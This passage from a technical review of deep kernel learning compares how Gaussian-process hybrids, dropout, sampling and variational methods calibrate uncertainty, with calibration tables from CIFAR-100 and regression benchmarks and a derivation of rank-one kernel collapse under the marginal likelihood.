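Recent samplers are much faster. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling now takes about as long as training if the chain starts from a trained network, where it used to take 10 to 100 times as long. They collect results for networks without a GP, from runs that sampled up to 218 million weights. The largest run fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights in total. On CIFAR-10, for example, a sampled 18-layer residual network had a test log likelihood of −0.26 and an accuracy of 91%, compared with −0.30 and 90% for a deep ensemble.

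The results of HMC depend heavily on where the chains start. In *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025) started parallel chains from random draws from the prior and found that the chains needed more than ten times as long as ordinary training, however many processors were available. They trained on about 1,000 handwritten digits from 0 to 7. Chains stopped after as long as ordinary training takes reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for one optimised network and 93.6% for a very long HMC run.

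Their remedy is to centre the prior on the optimised network and cut its variance to a tenth. Short chains then reached 93.0%. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. On unfamiliar inputs, such as the digits 8 and 9, this was 0.12 for a deep ensemble, 0.46 for the short chains and 0.71 for the long HMC run, so the short chains recovered much of the disagreement that the ensemble missed. But a prior centred on the optimised network uses the data twice, like the Airline priors of Lalchand and Rasmussen. For a deep kernel, it would also keep the sampler near the solution that may have overfitted.

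Prediction also takes a lot of computation, because each new input has to go through every sampled network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that it can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with one network, and they suggest compressing the samples into a smaller set after the run. A deep kernel requires still more computation and memory, because each sampled network has its own features and therefore its own kernel matrix to factorise and store.

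Even for ordinary GPs, the computing time that sampling takes remains an obstacle when a model has to be refitted after every new measurement. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity*, say that each fit usually needs 100 to 1,000 posterior samples. They replace the samples with a few kernels of different types, optimise each one and weight it by its marginal likelihood. This made active learning, in which the model chooses the next measurement, up to 27 times faster. The method is reasonable for kernels with a handful of hyperparameters. With deep kernels, it could give the most weight to whichever kernel had overfitted most, because overfitting raises the marginal likelihood.

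## Image classifiers with a Gaussian process on top: calibration tests and variational averaging

Variational methods are a cheaper alternative to sampling. They choose a simple distribution $q(\mathbf w)$ over the weights, adjust it by gradient steps to resemble the posterior, and average predictions over draws from it. SVDKL already does this for the function values $\mathbf u$ at the inducing points. If these points sit in feature space, extending the method to the weights adds a second penalty to the ELBO:

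$$\mathcal L = \sum_{n=1}^N \mathbb E_{q(\mathbf u)q(\mathbf w)}\big[\log p(y_n\mid f(x_n))\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf u)\Vert p(\mathbf u)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf w)\Vert p(\mathbf w)\big).$$

Early work on image classifiers mostly skipped this step and assumed that a GP on top of a convolutional network would give calibrated probabilities by itself.

### Three hybrids on CIFAR-100

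In *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (2018), Tran, Bonilla and colleagues tested that assumption on three existing models. SVDKL and GPDNN both apply a GP to the features of a convolutional network. The third, the convolutional GP, has no network and builds its kernel by comparing small patches of the images. The hardest test was CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. For this test, they used a network with 150 convolutional layers and 64 output features, and trained without data augmentation.

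A reliability diagram groups the test images by the classifier's confidence and plots each group's accuracy against that confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it. In the 2018 version of the paper, SVDKL and the convolutional GP were overconfident and GPDNN was underconfident. Tran and colleagues used batches of 100 images instead of 1,000 in the version they published in 2019. There they dropped this distinction and described the hybrids as tending towards overconfidence.

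The table gives the expected calibration errors on CIFAR-100 for four training set sizes, from the supplement to the published version. The last column gives the Brier score with all the data, which is the squared difference between each predicted probability and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), summed over classes. Lower is better for both.

| Method | ECE, 1/8 of the data | ECE, 1/4 | ECE, 1/2 | ECE, all | Brier, all |
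|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.458 | 0.374 | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.747 |
| GPDNN | 0.569 | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.445 | 0.986 |
| Convolutional GP | 0.564 | 0.536 | 0.506 | 0.476 | 1.155 |
| SVDKL | 0.443 | 0.550 | 0.425 | 0.182 | 0.769 |
| Plain network, recalibrated | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.628 |
| Network with dropout | 0.220 | 0.136 | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.462 |
| Random-feature GP with dropout | 0.098 | 0.019 | 0.064 | 0.116 | 0.452 |

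A GP output layer does not reliably improve calibration. With all the data, SVDKL was better calibrated than the plain network, but GPDNN and the convolutional GP were much worse. GPDNN's Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.99 that results from giving every class a probability of 1%, and the convolutional GP's was worse than that. On CIFAR-10 with a 30-layer network, both GPDNN (0.139) and SVDKL (0.158) had a higher calibration error than the plain network (0.115).

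The Brier scores also help with the disagreement over GPDNN. Suppose a classifier is never overconfident, so that among images with confidence $c$, at least a fraction $c$ of its answers are right. The true class then gets an average probability of at least $c^2$, and the squared probabilities for each image add up to at most $c$. The Brier score is therefore at most $1+c-2c^2$, which is never more than 1.125. GPDNN scored 1.318 with an eighth of the data, so it must have been overconfident in that run. The 2018 runs may have behaved differently because they used larger batches.

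### Random features and dropout, step by step

Tran and colleagues argued that the convolutional filters, not just the GP, need a distribution. Their own model replaces the GP with an approximation that looks like a network layer, so that one method can average over everything:

1. Convolutional layers with weights $\Psi$ turn an image $x$ into a feature vector $c(x)$.
2. A matrix $\Omega$ with $R$ random columns $\omega_r\sim\mathcal N(0,\Lambda^{-1})$ multiplies the features, where $\Lambda$ contains the squared lengthscales. Negative results become zero:
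$$\phi_r(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{R}}\,\max\big(0,\ \omega_r^\top c(x)\big).$$
3. A linear layer with standard Gaussian weights $\mathbf v$ gives the function value $f(x)=\phi(x)^\top\mathbf v$. Each class has its own weights, and a softmax turns the values into probabilities.

Because the weights are independent with variance 1, the covariance of two function values is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x') = \frac{2\sigma^2}{R}\sum_{r=1}^R \max(0,\omega_r^\top c)\,\max(0,\omega_r^\top c').$$

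As $R$ grows, this average converges to the arc-cosine kernel of order one. With lengthscales of 1, this kernel equals $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\pi}\lVert c\rVert\lVert c'\rVert\,[\sin\alpha+(\pi-\alpha)\cos\alpha]$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two feature vectors. The GP is now a Bayesian linear layer. Replacing the maximum with sines and cosines gives the squared exponential kernel instead.

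The kernel choice affects the error bars. A squared exponential kernel has the same prior variance everywhere, and its error bars return to that level far from the training features. For the arc-cosine kernel, the angle between two identical inputs is zero and the formula gives $\sigma^2\lVert c\rVert^2$, so the prior variance depends on the length of the feature vector and the error bars have no fixed level to return to.

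The model now contains three sets of weights: the filters $\Psi$, the random frequencies $\Omega$ and the last layer $\mathbf v$. Monte Carlo dropout supplies an approximate posterior for all three. For a weight matrix $W$, the variational distribution is

$$W = M\,\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf z), \qquad z_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(\pi),$$

where $M$ contains adjustable numbers and each $z_i$ switches a whole column on or off. Tran and colleagues set $\pi=0.5$ throughout. Training draws new switches for every batch and maximises the ELBO, whose penalty reduces approximately to $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2$ for each matrix. In practice this is ordinary training with dropout and weight decay. The difference comes at prediction time, when the switches stay random and the model averages the class probabilities over repeated passes. A separate mean and variance for every weight would double the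 number of parameters, while dropout needs only one number per weight.

Tran and colleagues kept the kernel's own parameters fixed because training became unstable when they learned them jointly with the frequencies. They also tried building $\Omega$ from structured matrices, which performed about as well and needs storage proportional to the number of random features plus the number of inputs to the layer, instead of their product.

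### Less data, and letters instead of digits

On CIFAR-100, the new model had a much lower calibration error than the earlier hybrids at every training size. With 6,250 images (about 62 per class), its error was 0.098, compared with at least 0.443 for the other GP models. Its advantage shrank with more data, and with the full dataset its calibration error was four times that of a network with dropout. The published paper describes the model as slightly underconfident on the deeper networks.

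The fixed dropout rate could explain this. If $M$ has an entry of 2 and its column is on half the time, the weight is either 0 or 2 and has a standard deviation of 1, whether the network was trained on 6,000 images or 50,000. A real posterior narrows as data accumulate. Training can make the network's output less sensitive to the switches, but nothing makes this adjustment depend on the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error of the 30-layer network with dropout similarly fell from 0.049 to 0.014 and then rose to 0.046 as the training set grew.

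The recalibrated network had the lowest calibration error with all the data. Recalibration divides the classifier's scores by one constant, chosen on held-out images. It cannot change which class scores highest, and holding out labelled images leaves fewer for training. The recalibrated network's Brier score of 0.628 was much worse than the new model's 0.452.

Recalibration also failed on unfamiliar images. Tran and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST digits and tested them on not-MNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J. None of the ten digit classes is correct for a letter, so a good model should spread its probability widely across them. They measured this spread by entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 2.30 for equal probabilities on ten classes. The recalibrated deep network still made many confident predictions on letters, while the dropout network and the random-feature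 GP with dropout were considerably more uncertain.

GPDNN was very uncertain about most letters when its network was shallow, but with a deep network a large share of its predictions had low entropy. Tran and colleagues suggest that inducing points represent uncertainty well for test points far from the training data, but not for those close to it. A deeper network may well move more letters close to the digits in feature space, which is called feature collapse. The paper does not measure distances between features, so this explanation is untested. It also shows these results only as curves.

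### What the GP adds

A plain network with dropout does nearly as well as the full model. Across 12 comparisons, covering two CIFAR-10 networks and one CIFAR-100 network at four training sizes each, the dropout network had the lower calibration error in eight and the GP version had the lower Brier score in eight. The GP seems to have helped most when data were scarce and the network was deep. With an eighth of the training data, it cut calibration error from 0.220 to 0.098 for a deep network on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 0.025 to 0.103 for a shallow network on CIFAR-10.

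Results with AlexNet, an older image network, were also mixed. Replacing its large fully connected layers with the structured GP cut the number of parameters from 30 million to 2.3 million. On CIFAR-100, the error rate fell from 59.4% to 45.9%, but the calibration error rose from 0.058 to 0.127. On CIFAR-10, both fell. Tran and colleagues conclude that adding a GP does not generally improve on a standard convolutional network.

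They also applied dropout to the filters of GPDNN, leaving its GP layer unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the shallow network then had a calibration error of 0.012, compared with 0.206 for optimised filters, and the 30-layer network had 0.036, compared with 0.139. On CIFAR-100 the same change failed, with 82% of answers wrong and a calibration error of 0.527. The dropout figures already appear in the 2018 version, so those runs may have used a different batch size from the runs with optimised filters.

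When this combination trains successfully, most of the improvement comes from the treatment of the filters. That does not prove that averaging is responsible, because dropout also regularises the network during training, and these networks had no data augmentation to protect them from overfitting. Training with dropout and then predicting with the switches fixed would separate the two effects, but Tran and colleagues do not report that control.

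### Averaging over features instead of weights

Other researchers put the distribution on the network's output. In an ordinary deep kernel each input has one feature vector. Liu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Latent-Variable Kernel Learning*, gave each input $x_i$ a distribution over feature vectors $\mathbf z_i$, whose mean and variance come from the network:

$$q(\mathbf z_i\mid x_i)=\mathcal N\big(\mathbf z_i;\ \boldsymbol\mu_{\mathbf w}(x_i),\ \operatorname{diag}\,\boldsymbol\nu_{\mathbf w}(x_i)\big).$$

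The ELBO has an added penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(\mathbf z_i\mid x_i)\Vert p(\mathbf z_i\mid x_i))$ for each input, which limits how freely the network can rearrange the training points. Letting the variances go to zero and dropping the penalty gives the ordinary deep kernel. Training still optimises the weights $\mathbf w$ to a single setting.

If the prior on the features is the same standard Gaussian for every input, the optimiser can reduce the penalty to zero by making the features independent of the input. All pairs of inputs then have the same expected kernel value, and Liu and colleagues prove that the model predicts a constant. This failure, called posterior collapse, occurred on their 50-point test function. They avoided it by centring each prior on the original input, which keeps different inputs apart. They also replaced the Gaussian $q$ with a more flexible distribution, produced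 by ten small random steps, because the exact posterior over features is often far from Gaussian.

On the Boston dataset, with 456 training points, the ordinary deep kernel had an average test log likelihood of −48.67 over ten splits, with a standard deviation of 57. The latent-variable version scored −0.38, and a sparse GP without a network scored −0.48. The deep kernel's network had only about 2,100 weights and was trained on batches of 256, so neither a small network nor random batches prevented the failure. The model began to overfit after about 200 steps and was severely underestimating variances after 500.

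Much of this success comes from the penalty weight $\beta$, which protects small datasets largely by preventing the network from learning new features. Liu and colleagues used $\beta=1$ on the three small datasets and 0.01 on the large ones. In their one-dimensional example, $\beta=1$ left the network so little freedom that the model behaved like an ordinary GP. On the small wine-quality dataset, the model scored −1.1668, nearly the same as the sparse GP's −1.1666. When they lowered $\beta$ on Boston, the overfitting and the narrow error bars returned.

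The protection mattered less with enough data. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary deep kernel had an accuracy of 91.9% and a log likelihood of −0.355, compared with 91.8% and −0.371 for the latent-variable version. Unfamiliar inputs remain a concern because one optimised network computes the feature variance, and nothing in the objective makes that variance large for inputs the network has never seen.

### An ensemble inside the kernel

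Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Probabilistic Kernels for Sample-Efficient Learning*, did put a distribution on the weights, which they represent by an ensemble of networks. They average the kernel over pairs of networks:

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E_{\mathbf w,\mathbf w'}\big[k\big(g_{\mathbf w}(x),\,g_{\mathbf w'}(x')\big)\big].$$

A single GP then uses this kernel. Training updates all the networks together to maximise the marginal likelihood, with a term that shares gradients between networks with similar weights. On a dataset of medical scan slices with 384 input variables and between 50 and 500 labels, the method had a clearly lower RMSE than ordinary DKL and varied less between trials. With 100 labels, the predicted variance was highly correlated with the squared error.

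This is still empirical Bayes in the sense that Mallick and colleagues choose the distribution over weights that best fits the targets. Their objective is the marginal likelihood of one averaged kernel, with no prior over the weights.

Averaging kernels also differs from averaging predictions. Suppose $k(\mathbf z,\mathbf z)=1$ and ten networks map a new input to ten widely separated points. The input's prior variance is an average over all 100 pairs of networks, and only the ten pairs that match a network with itself contribute, so the variance is 0.1. If all ten networks mapped the input to the same point, the variance would be 1. With the kernel in this form, disagreement about the features of an unfamiliar input narrows the error bar. Averaging the ten networks' separate predictions would leave a variance near 1 if each network placed the input far from its training features.

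### Inducing points that depend on the input

In ordinary sparse GPs, all inputs share one set of inducing points. *Input Dependent Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2021) trains a network to produce a set of inducing points for each input, along with the mean and covariance of the function values at those points. This is called amortisation, because one network replaces a separate optimisation for every input. *Amortized Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (Matias, Mattos and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to deep kernels and made the amortisation network share parameters with the feature network.

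Matias and colleagues aim to stop the kernel from correlating inputs that are far apart. In SVDKL, the network can change the features to improve the fit while the distribution over inducing values adjusts separately. When the features and this distribution share parameters, a change that improves the fit also changes the KL penalty, which limits how much the fit term can dominate. They report substantially better accuracy and log likelihood than DKL on CIFAR-100. The method averages only over function values and still learns a single value for each network weight, though it changes which values training favours.

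*From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks* independently compares the amortised model with SVDKL on six regression datasets, using networks that output 16 features. The amortised model had a better test log likelihood on five of them. On Wine, it scored −1.21 and SVDKL scored −1.44. Most of the other differences were smaller than the variation between data splits.

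On at least one dataset, these scores are little help in judging overconfidence. All six models scored about −0.75 on Kin40K, although their RMSEs ranged from 0.073 to 0.109. An error bar matched to an RMSE of 0.073 would give a score of about +1.20. A constant error bar of about 0.83 would give the reported score, so the error bars there were probably more than ten times too wide.

### Additive kernels and a Bayesian last layer

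The same paper proposes the deep additive kernel, which applies a separate one-dimensional GP to each feature and adds the results. Wilson and colleagues had already used additive kernels in SVDKL, but the new model simplifies the calculation by fixing a grid of $M$ points for each feature and writing each GP as a weighted sum of $M$ known functions. The weights have a standard Gaussian prior, so the GP again becomes a Bayesian linear layer. With 16 features and seven grid points per feature, this layer has 112 weights and a bias.

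The approximate posterior gives each of these weights an independent Gaussian, and training optimises the rest of the network as usual. On CIFAR-100, with a pre-trained 34-layer network and batches of 128, the plain network had a calibration error of 0.086 and an accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 0.049 and 74.5% for SVDKL and 0.041 and 76.8% for the additive kernel. A deep kernel with ordinary inducing points had a calibration error of 0.003, but only because it failed to learn and classified just 1% of images correctly.

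With batches of 1,024, SVDKL's calibration error rose to 0.148 and the additive kernel's to 0.056. SVDKL's accuracy fell to 66.5%. The cause probably differs from that of the similar batch-size effect Ober and colleagues found, because SVDKL's ELBO got worse here instead of better, from −0.059 to −0.103. Training made 200 passes through the data at both batch sizes, so the larger batches allowed only an eighth as many gradient steps. The additive kernel may have done better because it is easier to train.

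*SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) made such layers faster by using functions that are zero for most inputs. With 1,025 grid points per feature, only 12 functions are nonzero for any one input. This permits a much finer grid, but the posterior is still a set of independent Gaussians on the GP layer's weights.

### Why a variational posterior can be too narrow

Maximising the ELBO over $q$ is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$, where $p$ is the exact posterior. This divergence heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability where $p$ has almost none, but hardly penalises it for leaving out regions where $p$ has plenty. A simple $q$ therefore tends to concentrate within part of the region where $p$ has most of its probability.

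If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best approximation with independent weights gives each a variance of $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

| Quantity | Exact variance | Variance under independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ or $w_2$ alone | 1 | 0.19 |
| $w_1-w_2$ | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| $w_1+w_2$ | 3.8 | 0.38 |

The data determine the difference well and the sum poorly. If predictions at the training inputs depend on the difference, their error bars are somewhat too wide. If the prediction at a new input depends on the sum, the approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.62 instead of 1.95, and its 95% interval contains the sum only about 46% of the time. The approximation can therefore be overconfident at new inputs even when its error bars at the training inputs are too wide.

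Separate peaks in the posterior cause a different error. A Gaussian $q$ that covers only one of two equal, well-separated peaks has a KL divergence of $\log 2=0.69$ from the full posterior, so the ELBO is within 0.69 nats of the log marginal likelihood. Even with a bound this tight, the error bar is less than half as wide as it should be in the two-setting example from the first section, where the standard deviation was 0.5 for either setting alone and 1.12 for the two combined.

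In their supplement, Tran and colleagues write the Monte Carlo dropout distribution as two Gaussians, one at zero and one at the learned value, each with a variance close to zero. Dropout can therefore represent the possibility that a column of weights is absent, but not that a weight is 1.8 when the learned value is 2. The KL divergence from a smooth prior also goes to infinity as the two Gaussians narrow. Training can ignore the infinite part because it does not depend on $M$, but the remaining objective is no longer a usable bound on the marginal likelihood.

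### All the weights or only the last layer

These methods all add some averaging, but they differ in what they average over:

| Model | Averages over | Keeps one optimised setting of |
|---|---|---|
| SVDKL | Function values at shared inducing points | All network weights |
| Random-feature GP with dropout | Filters, random frequencies and last layer | No network weights |
| Latent-variable deep kernel | Each input's features, and function values | All network weights |
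| Probabilistic kernel | An ensemble of networks, inside one kernel | The ensemble itself |
| Amortised deep kernel | Function values at inducing points chosen for each input | All network weights |
| Deep additive kernel | Last-layer weights | All earlier weights |

Write a prediction as $f(x)=\phi_{\mathbf w}(x)^\top\mathbf v$, where $\mathbf w$ contains the network's weights and $\mathbf v$ those of the last layer. For a given $\mathbf w$, let the posterior of $\mathbf v$ have mean $\mathbf m_{\mathbf w}$ and covariance $S_{\mathbf w}$. The variance of the prediction is then

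$$\operatorname{Var} f(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\mathbf w}\big[\phi_{\mathbf w}(x)^\top S_{\mathbf w}\,\phi_{\mathbf w}(x)\big]}_{\text{last layer}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\mathbf w}\big(\phi_{\mathbf w}(x)^\top\mathbf m_{\mathbf w}\big)}_{\text{features}}.$$

A Bayesian last layer computes the first term at one setting of $\mathbf w$ and omits the second. Ordinary DKL does the same, because its GP averages over functions of fixed features. In regression with few data, the GP computes this average exactly. The deep additive kernel is therefore a faster approximation to the averaging that DKL already performs. The same is true of variational Bayesian last layers, a baseline in the next section's benchmark.

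This limitation matters most under feature collapse, because no posterior over $\mathbf v$ can separate two images with the same features. Only different weights in the earlier layers could separate them. The deep additive kernel also rescales its features to between 0 and 1, so an unfamiliar input cannot be far outside the range of the training features.

Averaging over all the weights can supply the missing term, but only if the approximate posterior is wide enough in the directions that affect new inputs. The SGLD runs by Ober and colleagues, which hardly moved the weights, lowered the deep kernel's calibration error on CIFAR-10 only slightly. Tran and colleagues got a much larger improvement by using dropout on the filters, though part of it may be due to regularisation. They did not compare dropout with HMC on the same deep kernel, so it is unknown how much of the exact posterior's spread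 dropout recovers.

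## Changing the objective instead of averaging: rank-one kernels and predictive training

Sampling and dropout keep the marginal likelihood and average over many settings of the weights. Choosing one setting with a different objective takes less computation, because prediction needs only one pass through one network. The usual explanation of the overfitting, as in *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels* (2023), is that empirical Bayes works well until there are too many hyperparameters. Zhu, Yuchi and Xie (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes with Low-Rank Deep Kernel Decomposition*, also attribute the overfitting to the objective. They prove that the marginal likelihood favours a degenerate kernel whenever the network is flexible enough to produce one.

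### A kernel made of network outputs

Zhu and colleagues drop the standard kernel that a deep kernel applies to the network's features and use the inner product of the features instead:

$$k(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')=\sum_{i=1}^r\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x').$$

They call this a deep basis kernel. The function is a weighted sum of the network's $r$ outputs, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$, where each $w_i$ has a standard Gaussian prior. The kernel matrix has rank at most $r$, so exact training takes on the order of $Nr^2$ operations instead of $N^3$. An ordinary deep kernel approximated with $r$ inducing points has the same form, with a final layer computed from the kernel values between the input and the inducing points. The analysis is therefore also relevant to SVDKL.

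### Why a flexible kernel collapses to rank one

Fix the training inputs and suppose there is one true function, with values $\boldsymbol\mu$ at those inputs. The targets are these values plus independent noise, whose variances form a diagonal matrix $D$. The GP assigns the targets a zero-mean Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. Since $\mathbf y^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf y=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top)$, averaging the log marginal likelihood over repeated draws of the noise gives

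$$\mathbb E[\log p(\mathbf y)]=-\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}S)+\text{const},\qquad S=\mathbb E[\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top]=\boldsymbol\mu\boldsymbol\mu^\top+D.$$

In terms of $P=\Sigma^{-1}$ this is $\tfrac12\log|P|-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(PS)$, which is concave in $P$. Its gradient is $\tfrac12(P^{-1}-S)$, so the unique maximum is at

$$\Sigma=S=\boldsymbol\mu\boldsymbol\mu^\top+D.$$

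If the noise variance is the same everywhere, the model's noise term accounts for $D$, and the best kernel matrix is the rank-one matrix $\boldsymbol\mu\boldsymbol\mu^\top$. The GP becomes $f(x)=w\,\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ equals the true function at the training inputs and only the number $w$ is uncertain.

With 200 training points, a mean square function value of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior variance of $w$ is $0.1/(0.1+200)=0.0005$, which is a standard deviation of 0.022. The error bar on $f$ is therefore 2.2% of the network's output at every input. It is 0.067 where the output is 3 and zero where the output is 0. An input's distance from the training data has no direct effect on the error bar.

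This kernel gives the right mean and the right noise level at the training inputs. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues show that it also minimises the expected squared error there when the noise variance is known. But the theorem does not constrain $\phi$ between or beyond the training points, so the network can extrapolate in any way and still get a 2.2% error bar.

### How much the assumptions matter

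The derivation lets $\Sigma$ be any covariance matrix, but a real network may not be able to reach the optimum. The derivation also averages over the noise, while in practice there is only one draw. With one draw, $S$ becomes $\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top$, the degenerate solution that Lotfi and colleagues describe, and the marginal likelihood has no maximum. With $\Sigma=\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top+\varepsilon I$ and 200 points, every tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ adds about 229 nats to the log marginal likelihood. Zhu and colleagues prevent this in their experiments by keeping the noise variance above $10^{-6}$.

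The assumption of a single true function matters most. If the data contained many functions drawn from the same process, $S$ would be the average of their outer products, and the optimum would be the process's true covariance plus noise. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the collapse comes from treating a regression dataset as one draw of a function.

This also weakens an argument in the 2025 reply by Wilson and colleagues. They note that maximizing the marginal likelihood (in practice, an ELBO) successfully trains millions of decoder parameters in variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data such as images. But an autoencoder's training images are thousands of separate draws from the distribution it has to learn, while a deep kernel for regression usually has only one such draw to learn from.

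### Noise that varies between inputs

Suppose the noise varies between points but the model has a single noise variance, as GPs usually do. Zhu and colleagues show that the best rank-$r$ kernel then uses the $r$ largest eigenvalues of $S$, and that the best noise variance is the average of the remaining eigenvalues. For example, if 100 points have a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and another 100 have a standard deviation of 1, the fitted noise variance with a rank-one kernel is about 0.5, whatever the function is.

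The 95% interval is then about ±1.39 everywhere, which is too wide for the quiet half of the data and too narrow for the noisy half. It contains nearly all of the quiet targets but only 84% of the noisy ones. Overall coverage looks tolerable at 92% because it averages the two.

### The training loss term by term

The remedy in the 2026 revision is a new loss. As in SVDKL, training maintains a Gaussian distribution, here over the last-layer weights, with mean $\mathbf m$ and covariance $LL^\top$. At an input $x$ it gives a mean $\hat\mu=\mathbf m^\top\phi(x)$ and a function variance $\hat v=\lVert L^\top\phi(x)\rVert^2$. For a batch of $b$ points, the loss to minimise is

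$$\frac1b\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log\mathcal N\big(y;\hat\mu,\hat v+\sigma_n^2\big)+\alpha\,\frac{\tilde k-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_n^2}\Big]+\frac{\beta}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mathbf m,LL^\top)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $\tilde k$ is the largest value of $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$ in the batch.

**Predictive likelihood.** Predictive training fits each point with $\log\mathcal N(y;\hat\mu,\sigma_n^2+\hat v)$, whereas the ELBO uses $\log\mathcal N(y;\hat\mu,\sigma_n^2)-\hat v/(2\sigma_n^2)$. Increasing $\hat v$ always lowers the ELBO term, however bad the prediction is. For a prediction that misses by 2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, raising $\hat v$ from 0 to 3.75 lowers the ELBO term from −8.23 to −15.73 but raises the predictive log likelihood from −8.23 to −2.11. A model trained on predictive likelihood can therefore learn wide error bars where its errors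 are large. Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner introduced this change for sparse GPs in 2020.

The second term, the trace penalty, penalises differences in prior variance, which for this kernel is $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$. If the noise variance is 0.1 and two inputs have prior variances of 1 and 0.01, the penalty before weighting is 0 for the first and 4.95 for the second. The penalty discourages a rank-one kernel, because a single feature of constant length can only be $+c$ or $-c$, so the function can take only two values. But it doesn't prevent feature collapse, because if the network maps every input to the same features, all the prior variances are equal and the penalty is zero.

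The last term is a KL penalty that keeps the distribution over the last-layer weights $\mathbf w$ close to its prior. It applies only to these weights, and with $\beta=1$ it has the same weight as in the ELBO.

The predictive term also changes the meaning of $\hat v$. In a GP, the function variance shrinks as data accumulate, but here it has to stay large wherever the measurements are noisy, even with a million points. This is because the model has no other way to vary its noise level. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the distribution over $\mathbf w$ a "(pseudo-)posterior". One can't read $\hat v$ as epistemic uncertainty, so it is a poor guide to where another measurement would help.

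The 2025 version instead combined a trace penalty in training with a constant prior variance at prediction time, which restores some uncertainty at new inputs with small features. The revised method corrects the variance only during training.

### Steps with varying noise

Zhu and colleagues first tested the loss on one-dimensional data. The true mean is nearly constant on four stretches, with sharp jumps between them, and the noise standard deviation is $2\lvert\sin 10x\rvert$, which ranges from 0 to 2. They trained on 500 to 100,000 points.

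Deep basis kernels had better predictive accuracy and test log likelihoods than an ordinary GP or an ordinary deep kernel. Training with the predictive loss gave a substantially better log likelihood than training with the exact marginal likelihood. With the rank limited to one, the single learned feature resembled the true mean, but the error bars could not match the noise. Performance stopped improving at a rank of about eight. The rank-one feature looks like the one in the theorem, but Zhu and colleagues imposed that rank and trained on a different loss, so the resemblance is not evidence that larger networks collapse without that constraint.

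### Ten regression datasets

The main benchmark has ten datasets with between 12,000 and 466,600 training points. All models used the same network design and 128 basis functions or inducing points. One baseline, the variational Bayesian last layer (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024), puts a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights and maximises the ELBO. Zhu and colleagues gave it the same features as one of their deep basis kernels, so the two differ only in the training objective.

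The table gives the test log likelihood (higher is better) for both models under both kinds of objective.

| Dataset | Bayesian last layer: ELBO | Same features: new loss | SVDKL: ELBO | SVDKL: 2020 predictive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pol | 1.68 | 2.97 | 1.70 | 2.96 |
| Elevators | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Kin40K | 1.87 | 2.16 | 1.82 | 2.10 |
| Protein | −0.82 | −0.74 | −0.83 | −0.74 |
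| Keggdirected | 1.05 | 1.65 | 1.04 | 1.65 |
| Slice | 2.14 | 2.35 | 2.26 | 2.43 |
| Keggundirected | 0.69 | 1.76 | 0.69 | 1.74 |
| 3Droad | −0.22 | 0.20 | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| Song | −1.17 | −1.11 | −1.17 | −1.12 |
| Buzz | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Training on a predictive loss gave better results than the ELBO on every dataset. Switching SVDKL from the ELBO to the 2020 predictive loss raised the score by 0.41 on average, while then switching to a deep basis kernel built from inducing points and trained on the new loss added only 0.014. The trace penalty may matter more for kernels without inducing points, which have no standard kernel to supply a variance correction. On Pol and Keggdirected, a small trace penalty improved these kernels' scores, and the weight of the KL penalty made less difference.

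The gains come from better error bars, as mean absolute errors changed little. Both ELBO models predicted more accurately than the deep basis kernels on Protein, as did the Bayesian last layer on 3Droad. The continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the whole predicted distribution is from the observed value, is less sensitive to extreme misses than the log likelihood. For the model with the Bayesian last layer's features on 3Droad, the log likelihood rose by 0.42, but the continuous ranked probability score improved only from 0.161 to 0.160.

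SVDKL did not fail here the way it did on small datasets. Its mean absolute error on Pol was 0.021. If the errors were Gaussian, their RMSE would be about 0.027, and a constant error bar of that size would score 2.2. SVDKL scored 1.70, which is what a constant error bar of 0.044 would score if the RMSE were also 0.044. That would mean many tiny errors and a few large ones, with error bars too wide for most points and too narrow for the rest.

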